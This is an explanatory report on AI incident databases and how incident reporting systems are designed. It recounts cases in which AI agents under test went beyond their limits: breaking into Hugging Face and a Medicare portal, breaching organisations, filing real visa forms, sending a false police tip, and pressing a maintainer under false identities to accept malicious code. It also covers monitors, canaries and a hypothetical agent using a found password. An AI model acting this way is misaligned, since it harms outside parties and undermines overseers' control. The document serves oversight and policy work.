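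The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also relies on the public for its entries. Its definition covers events that might cause harm as well as those that do, but only once they become public, which excludes anything a company has kept secret. Researchers often add their own classifications to such collections. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), for example, sorts 202 of the repository's privacy and ethics cases by cause, by who was responsible and by who disclosed them.

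The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly rich countries, has automated much of the work of tracking incidents. Its AI Incidents Monitor takes news articles from a commercial database, and AI-generated notes explain why each event qualifies as an incident (AI led to harm) or a hazard (AI could lead to harm). The monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, roughly twelve times the AIID's July total. Much of the difference probably comes from the monitor's looser criteria for inclusion. Its entries include a speech in which China's minister of state security warned about AI, and a lawsuit over training data.

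The monitor's total can also fall. It dropped from about 17,629, when the newest entry was dated 14 September, to about 17,048, when the newest was dated 16 September, presumably because the software merged or dropped some entries. Anyone comparing two totals would need to know whether the software changed in between.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a large language model to classify the AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The repository's team says that the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. All of the tracker's incidents come from the AIID, so a trend that appears in both has only one source.

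People caused about half of the incidents in the tracker on purpose, and about half involved systems for generating images, voices or video. The share that came from a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. AI may have become more reliable, or other kinds of incident may have grown faster, in which case the number of these failures could still have risen. For example, if they rose from 100 of 200 incidents in one year to 150 of 500 in a later one, their share would drop from 50% to 30%.

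Only 2% of incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository data happened before deployment. The cases developers disclosed in 2026 suggest this figure is low mainly because the public rarely hears about such incidents.

### What reaches the news

An event usually enters these databases only if someone notices the harm, someone connects it to AI, and a journalist reports it. A fake video of a prime minister easily meets all three conditions, but a job applicant rejected by faulty software may never learn that software was involved. Only five of the AIID's 148 new incidents concerned employment, pricing or other economic harm, but that is weak evidence that such harm is rare.

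The editors' interests also affect the record. Atherton, who writes the AIID's roundups, became curious about AI-made videos in Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. Fifteen of the 148 new titles concern Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat this count as a measure of how common such videos are there. His search preserved cases that the international press had ignored, and similar searches in other small countries might well find as many.

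The number of incidents added in a period also doesn't show how many happened in it. Only about four in ten of those added between May and July happened in those months, and a few date from 2020 or 2021. The AIID added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and 108 in the following three months. Its numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, compared with the 148 added from May to July. This 36% rise might reflect more harm, but Kosovo alone accounts for 15 of the 39 extra incidents.

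The most recent year is also always incomplete because editors add some incidents late. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AIID keeps revising its figures for past years. A government that looked only at the latest total could therefore think that harm had levelled off when the editors had not yet added all of that year's incidents.

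Yearly totals count each incident once, whatever its size. The AIID has one entry for scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee, one for Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users, and one for a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. MIT's severity scale is meant to correct this, but it can only be as good as the press reports that the model reads.

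*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) adds that the databases record different details, which makes them hard to combine. Adding up their totals would also count many events more than once. The databases are more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. A regulator who had never thought about AI-written quotations in court filings would find plenty of examples in them, and could then ask the courts how many they had seen.

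### Counts without a denominator

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous to use. That also depends on how much people use it, which is the denominator in the rate of harm. Roughly:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose reports double in a year while use triples. If the share of incidents that gets reported stays the same, incidents per use have fallen by a third. Now suppose use and the rate of harm stay the same, but journalists become more interested in AI and the share reported rises from 10% to 20%. Reports double even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

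In every row of this table, the number of reports doubles:

| Use | Share of incidents reported | Incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Double |
| Unchanged | Rises from 10% to 20% | Unchanged |
| Triples | Unchanged | Fall by a third |
| Triples | Rises from 10% to 20% | Fall by two thirds |
| Triples | Falls from 10% to 5% | Rise by a third |

The scenario in the last row is quite possible. Reporters may lose interest in a type of harm once it becomes common, so the fiftieth lawyer to cite a non-existent case may not make the news.

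The AIID's reports rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, and by October 2025 the year's count had passed the 2024 total, according to Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*. Chatbot use almost certainly grew faster after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. So harm per conversation may well have fallen, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing what share of the harm reached the press.

The right denominator also depends on the harm. For robotaxis it is the distance driven, which their operators know. For scams it might be the number of people scammers contact, which nobody knows. For AI agents it would be the number of tasks or actions, and developers have most of that information. Companies and statistical offices publish usage surveys and conversation data, which would supply the denominator for only some harms.

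The OECD compares incidents with all AI news and finds that their share has fallen even though they get more media attention. This is a sensible check on whether the press is just writing more about AI, but it is a weak measure of safety. More AI news about share prices, for example, would lower the incident share even if AI were no safer.

The raw count of incidents matters for some purposes. A police fraud unit has to deal with every victim, however many other people use AI harmlessly. But a legislature that wants to know whether newer systems are safer needs the incident rate.

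### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. The AIID listed the break-in as Incident 1604.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research released outside reviews the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test would score them. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but finding out how many agents had taken part, and why, required the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI held.

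After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began an extensive review of its models' past activity, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Anthropic also started reviewing its own transcripts in July. These two reviews uncovered most of the other known cases of 2026, which might still be unknown if the attack had not happened.

### The Medicare portal

One of the cases OpenAI's review found happened in Australia a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the Australian government described the effects as minor.

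Emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament give an unusually exact history. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets it out:

- **19 June, about 4 to 5 am in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).** The agent enters the portal.
- **By 12 August.** OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
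- **10 September.** OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, provides for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September.** Staff see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September.** They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.

The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

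Australia was responsible for some of the remaining delay. Its systems had not detected the breach in June, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry would examine why. But OpenAI could have telephoned the government. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

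The case also shows how a database built on news can repeat the mistakes in its sources. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than other accounts do. A researcher who relied on it would calculate that OpenAI took 54 days to tell Australia, when it took 84.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cyber security evaluations. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports the company's defence of such tests, which is that developers run them before release because they don't yet know what a model can do. This is a fair argument for testing, but a less convincing explanation of why nobody noticed the breaches at the time.

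US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, a security firm, had seen unusual activity before 23 July. The company's first reply did not address the question, and a follow-up letter from his office repeated it. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them. Anthropic has promised to work with METR on an independent review.

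Government testers had a similar problem. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. In the most serious case, described in an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), an agent reportedly tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

Anthropic then widened its search from cyber security tests to any test in which Claude might have reached the internet, and on 9 October it reported several less serious cases. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted the real form instead, filing 20 incomplete applications for US visas. The State Department processed none of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the applications to August 2025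 and one to May 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives only the months.

Another Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The site's filter had marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable". The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025, so a developer that monitored only its newest and most capable systems would have missed the tip.

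According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic's report did not name the organisations involved because, the company said, some of them had asked it not to. The details about Philadelphia and the visa forms are public because the police and the State Department supplied them. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the rest.

### How long it took people to find out

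The table lists the dates for the main cases. All dates are in 2026 unless marked, and a dash means that the accounts cited for the case give no date.

| Case | Happened | Discovered | Those affected told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face found it first | 16 July |
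| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | About 23 July, judging by Casar's letter | — | 30 July |
| Claude's visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026, according to PJ Media | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

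Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 84 days, and Philadelphia learned of the tip after 81. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, while Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine to report it. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore have helped Australia much more than Philadelphia. Discovering incidents earlier requires someone to read the transcripts sooner.

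All five cases happened during tests, and in four of them the developer found the incident before the affected organisation did. Philadelphia's police had an ordinary-looking junk message and the State Department had some incomplete forms, so neither had an obvious reason to suspect an AI model. Even after OpenAI's email, the Australian government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

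The public databases could not have included these events promptly. Atherton published the AIID's roundup for May to July on 11 August. It includes the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had announced, but not the Medicare breach or the police tip, although both happened in those months. OpenAI had the Medicare breach in its internal records by the following day.

Developers had the records but for a long time didn't look through them for such events, partly because a company that runs billions of tests can't have people read them all, and automated monitors miss things. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Such reports were mostly unavailable in the 2026 cases because the people affected usually didn't know there was anything to report.

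A government would have needed access to developers' logs, or a requirement that developers search them and report what they found, as well as monitoring of its own systems. Australia had no such requirement at the time, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies could still choose whether to disclose. Australia and the United States have since moved to require prompt notice.

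### How common are such events?

The disclosed cases are not enough to answer this question, because their number depends on how hard the companies searched, just as the number of Kosovo entries in the AIID depended on Atherton's curiosity. Anthropic first looked for incidents as serious as its cyber security breaches and found no others. When it looked for less serious ones, it found the visa forms and the police tip. A wider search would probably find more cases even if its models had not misbehaved more often.

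The cases are also a poor way to compare companies. A company that has disclosed nothing may have well-behaved models, may not have searched for incidents, or may have searched and not reported what it found. If governments and journalists treat the number of disclosures as a measure of danger, the most open company will look the most dangerous.

OpenAI's review comes closest to providing the denominator for an incident rate, because it covered billions of runs. To calculate that rate, outsiders would need the exact number of runs, a full count of the cases found and, as with Anthropic's monitor for its internal agents, an estimate of how many the review missed. OpenAI could make that estimate by planting known examples in its logs and checking how many the search found.

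People would also have to agree on what to count as one incident. The 20 visa forms could be one incident or 20. The attack on Hugging Face could be one, or about 700 if each participating agent counts separately. Sidhu and colleagues list this question among the unsolved problems of incident governance. The choice could change a company's incident rate by a factor of hundreds.

The cases establish that such events happen and that the affected organisations can fail to notice them. One well-documented example is enough to refute the claim that a government would surely know if an AI agent had broken into its computers. Although the cases don't provide a rate of incidents, their dates show how long discovery took, even at large, well-funded companies.

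Tracing an incident may take longer as more agents work for customers. In a developer's own tests, one company usually has the instructions, the transcript and the network logs. Sidhu and colleagues point out that once an agent is in use elsewhere, the signs of an incident may be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the business that built the product. Privacy rules may also prevent the developer from searching customers' transcripts as freely as its own.

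More capable agents might also hide what they do. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*. That figure is a personal impression, and there is no agreed scale for checking it. She also observed that the agents had not tried hard to conceal their actions and that later ones could cover their tracks. If they did, a smaller share of incidents would be discovered, and the number on record could fall even as the real number rose.

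## How an incident reporting system is designed

In most of the 2026 cases, the developer chose when to search its records, what to disclose and whom to tell. An incident reporting system settles these questions in advance by specifying who reports a failure, which institution receives the report and what that institution does with it.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied such systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cyber security, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They set out seven choices that a designer faces:

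| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside groups, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How close to harm | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Obligation | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
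| What follows | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

An incident reporting system's purpose constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability. An engineer who expects her report to lead to a fine will write as little as she can, but a regulator that promises never to fine anyone has little power over a careless company. A government that wants both may need two systems, such as a voluntary one where companies share what went wrong and another where citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

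Researchers who want AI developers to report usually see learning as the main purpose. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt and colleagues argue that governments and developers both need to know in detail how frontier systems fail, because the systems' abilities are often unpredictable and their risks keep changing. Reports can also show where a safeguard failed, and they make it more normal for companies to admit mistakes.

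### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim describe an incident as the last step in a sequence. A hazard is a dangerous condition in a system, and it becomes a situation when the system interacts with the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event is one that caused harm.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, for example, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The hazard was a model that would go beyond its task, and the situation arose when testers gave it internet access. The event was a near miss because the maintainer refused the code. If the maintainer had accepted it and people had installed the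 software, it would probably have caused harm.

Whether anyone must report a near miss depends on how the rules define an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the EU's AI Act, unlike the AIID, define incidents by harm that has happened, so a near miss doesn't count. California's definition also includes one kind of event that comes before harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases a catastrophic risk.

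Near misses reveal weaknesses while there is still time to fix them. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their chart and clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

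Near misses are thought to be far more common than disasters. The usual figure, 300 to 1, comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. At that ratio, a company that studied only accidents with major injuries would learn from one accident in 330.

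Later safety researchers couldn't check Heinrich's estimate because they couldn't find his original records. The ratio must vary with the work, since a fall from a roof is much more likely to kill than a trip in an office. Minor accidents may also have different causes from major ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managors had taken falling injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe. Those rates mostly reflected everyday accidents and were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

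Nobody has a comparable ratio of near misses to disasters for AI, and there may not be a stable one. Factory workers slip more or less independently, but copies of one model share its weaknesses. A flaw in a popular agent might cause no harm for months and then, after a small change to the agent's tools, cause harm in thousands of places on the same day. Near misses are therefore better evidence of which safeguards are weak than of how many disasters to expect.

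Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely watch for near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. Such a system would need a threshold for what to report. Anthropic's internal monitor blocks thousands of actions in a month, and a regulator that received a report on each would struggle to find the few that mattered.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

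After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, invited pilots and others to report close calls. Many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works this way:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
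2. NASA's analysts read it and may telephone the reporter for details.
3. They remove the name and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the name on it as proof that the person reported.
4. NASA warns the FAA or others about urgent hazards and adds the anonymised account to a public database.

Reporters also get limited immunity. FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the penalty if the person reported within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not show that the person is unfit for the job, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years.

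A third body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the FAA's rules as freely as it criticises a pilot's decisions. The board determines an accident's probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't impose them. US law doesn't allow its conclusions to be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use the facts its investigators collect.

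Under this arrangement, one institution takes reports from people who admit mistakes, another punishes violations, and a third determines what causes accidents. A single AI agency that did all three would have to convince engineers that what they told one office would never reach another.

### Mandatory reports on medical devices and cyber attacks

Voluntary reporting works best for people who already want to report. Regulators of medical devices and cybersecurity rely more on legal duties. The cyber column shows what a 2022 US law instructs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require.

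| | Aviation safety reports | Medical devices | Cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Aviation workers | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Critical infrastructure companies |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| What they report | Anything they think unsafe | Deaths, serious injuries, certain malfunctions | Substantial incidents, ransom payments |
| Time limit | Ten days to qualify for a waiver | For manufacturers, usually 30 days, or five working days if urgent | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment |
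| Who receives it | NASA | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | CISA |
| What the public sees | Anonymised accounts | Most reports, without patients' names | Anonymised summaries |

Medical device manufacturers must report near misses, meaning malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. An AI regulator could borrow this test, but it would be harder to apply. Engineers usually know what happens when an infusion pump delivers ten times the dose, while the harm from an AI agent that gets past a control depends on what it then gains access to.

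A company can satisfy a mandatory reporting rule with a short, vague report, and the rule covers only the events its drafters anticipated. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) therefore proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from citizens. The mandatory reports would set a minimum for careless companies, and the other two kinds could reveal unfamiliar problems.

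Short deadlines are a problem because companies rarely understand an incident on the day they find it. One solution is to require a brief notice immediately and a full account later. A bill in the US Congress, described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would give frontier developers seven days for an initial report and let them add information as they learned it. Early reports will contain mistakes, so the recipient has to treat them as provisional and companies need to be able to correct them without penalty.

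### Who should report, and to whom

Developers have the logs, but other people may see things that aren't in them. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft which estimated that the FAA learned of 91% of them. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. In an emergency department, healthcare workers identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found some that the staff had missed.

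Pesticides may be the closest comparison to AI, because their harm can appear far from the manufacturer. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and most US states take part in reporting it. A government could collect reports about AI from a similar range of sources through several systems, like the FAA's eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, or through one system with different forms, as the FDA does for medicines.

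Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* against relying on the largest developers to report incidents. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and change its strategy from one device to the next. When a model runs on a criminal's own computer, no developer has the transcript, so the first report would have to come from a victim, a security company or an internet provider.

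Who receives the reports affects whether people trust the system. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also receives voluntary incident reports. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers might hesitate to send embarrassing details to an office close to politicians who could reward or punish them. NASA's role in aviation incident reporting was meant to avoid this worry.

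Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and worrying capabilities. How the companies use it is unclear. These categories also don't clearly cover an agent that breaks its limits without any attacker.

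National security is another basis for deciding who must report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research, and would require reports only of incidents that happen after deployment. That limit now looks like a mistake, since all the main cases of 2026 happened during tests.

### The American guidance of October 2026

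On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because of the executive order that also changed the Census survey. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' two main definitions.

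An "SI control incident" happens when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the means of keeping humans in charge. These limits can be explicit or implicit. A "control near-miss" is an event that stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer adds that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The UK agent's offer of malicious code was therefore a control incident, although it was only a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition.

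In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. Here is how the definitions would probably apply to four invented events:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a model's weights | Yes | No |
| An agent makes a payment nobody authorised | Not necessarily | Yes |
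| An agent, uninstructed, breaks into another company's server | Yes | Yes |
| An agent obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page | Usually | No |

The last event is a prompt injection, and the agencies classify the agent's actions as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. This makes sense for research, because an agent that obeys the wrong person needs a different remedy from one that exceeds its orders unprompted. It is less suitable as a test of whether to report, because the developer may need weeks to find out whether a hidden instruction was involved and should report the event before it knows.

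The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes many of them. Before a test, operators should give an agent only the access it needs and send its network traffic through a monitored gateway. They can also plant canaries, which are decoys outside the agent's limits that raise an alarm if the agent touches them. After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights and the environment it ran in, as far as investigators need them. Operators should restart agents only after checking that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.

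Hoefer reports that the agencies also want tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports. Companies must meet any existing legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. They can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should also inform the public as early as feasible.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* confirms that all ten practices are voluntary. However, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up the same month, has told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and has put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for this. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company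 in late 2026 could therefore reasonably be unsure whether it had to report a control incident, and to which office.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that NIST's guidance is written for developers and leaves out the organisations their agents attack. By the article's count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. The article recommends that potential victims keep their own logs where an agent can't alter them. Mitiga may profit from this advice, but it is still good, because a victim's log can be used to check the developer's account.

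### Finding the cause

A report that an AI agent broke into a server helps other developers only if somebody works out why it happened. Sidhu and colleagues explain that investigators need two kinds of record. Technical records show what the user asked, what the agent did and what permissions it had. Organisational records show who approved the set-up, which risks they had considered and who was responsible for stopping the agent. Without organisational records, investigators are likely to conclude only that the model misbehaved or an employee made a mistake, and neither conclusion points to a lasting remedy.

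Anthropic's breaches of three organisations had several causes. The TechRadar article reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the software around the model. Correcting the misunderstanding would prevent that accident, but it wouldn't reveal how the model behaves when it has good reason to suspect that a target is real, which matters more for later, more capable models.

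AI incidents can be hard to reproduce because a model may act differently in the same conditions, as participants noted at a NIST workshop described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But AI investigators have an advantage over air crash investigators. If the developer has kept the model and its environment, investigators can rerun the events hundreds of times, change one thing and see how often the failure recurs. This lets them estimate how likely the failure is, rather than only whether it can happen, and is a strong reason to preserve more than the transcript.

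Reruns are less helpful when a failure comes from several systems interacting. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise draft EU guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other until prices rose, although the sellers had made no agreement. Each algorithm may have worked as its owner intended, in which case nobody could correctly name a faulty system on a report form. Investigators would need logs from several companies, recorded with synchronised clocks.

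### One near miss, from log to safeguard

In a hypothetical example, a developer is testing an agent on a supposedly isolated machine. The agent has to tidy a copy of some customer records.

1. **02:14.** The log shows that the agent has noticed some missing records. It searches the machine and finds a password in an old settings file.
2. **02:31.** The agent uses the password to try to log in to the live customer database. The database refuses, but only because the password expired the day before.
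3. **02:32.** A monitor flags the attempt and suspends the agent.
4. **08:40.** An engineer saves the transcript, the network log, the model version and a copy of the machine where no agent can change them. She classes the event as a control near miss. A colleague argues that using a password nobody gave it already made this a full control incident. They record both views and report it either way.
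5. **That afternoon.** The developer sends CAISSI a short notice. It covers the points that Eurasia Review recommends for a near-miss record: the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained it and the effects.
6. **The following week.** Investigators rerun the test 100 times with a dummy database. The agent uses the password in 12 runs. When they add an instruction not to use any password it finds, it still does so in three. Clearer instructions seem to help but aren't enough.
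7. **The same week.** They also ask how the password got there. Staff had copied the machine from one used for live work, and nobody was responsible for checking copies. The network rules let every test machine reach the database because another team had once needed access.
8. **Two weeks later.** The developer scans every machine for passwords before a test and limits each one to the addresses it needs. Engineers plant a dummy password as a canary and run the test another 100 times. The agent tries the password in four runs, and the network blocks it each time. Four attempts are a weak test, so the engineers also attack the new rules directly.
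9. **A month later.** The developer sends CAISSI a full report. CAISSI removes the company's name and circulates the findings, and another developer discovers the same fault in its own test machines.

If the password had still been valid, the agent might have changed live customer records. A definition based on harm would not have required a report, and the second developer might have learned of the problem only by having an accident itself.

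### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI governance, uses the Hugging Face break-in to show what current rules miss. California officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely. The brief makes seven recommendations, each of which also raises a difficulty:

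| GovAI's proposal | A difficulty |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Minor events could bury serious ones |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Reports would contain secrets about unreleased models |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | Few qualified people have no ties to developers |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Someone running a downloaded model could remove the identifying marks |
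| Specify what data developers must keep | Logs may contain users' private information |
| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | It could protect negligent companies |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | A detailed lesson could help an attacker |

Most of these difficulties have practical answers. A regulator can set a threshold for near misses, limit who sees secret details and delay publication until companies have fixed a flaw. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from certain penalties if it meets stated conditions. It is the most disputed proposal because it takes something away from other people.

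### Should a report protect the company that files it?

Hoefer explains that companies might leave details out of incident reports because of legal liability. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need this information to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it to prove negligence, so the company's lawyers will probably advise it to write less.

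The US government began to move towards liability protection in November 2026, but accounts of its plans differ. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that task force officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also mentions protecting critical infrastructure providers that come forward.

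It matters which account is right, because a hospital attacked by an AI agent is in a very different position from the agent's developer. The hospital is a victim, and fear of a fine may be all that stops it from asking for help. A month earlier, Clayton had said of developers whose agents carry out such attacks, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

Aviation's reporting system spares an individual pilot a suspension or fine but doesn't stop passengers from suing the airline, so it is a weak precedent for protecting AI companies from liability. A closer equivalent would protect an engineer who reports a fault from dismissal or punishment without changing the company's liability.

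A better argument for protecting companies that report incidents is that governments often have no other way to learn of them. The FAA can learn of many violations from radar or air traffic controllers, but in several of the 2026 cases, only the developer could have connected the event to its agent. If a regulator would never have discovered an incident, then by promising not to fine the company it gives up only a penalty it couldn't have imposed. Victims are in much the same position, since they can't sue over an incident they don't know about.

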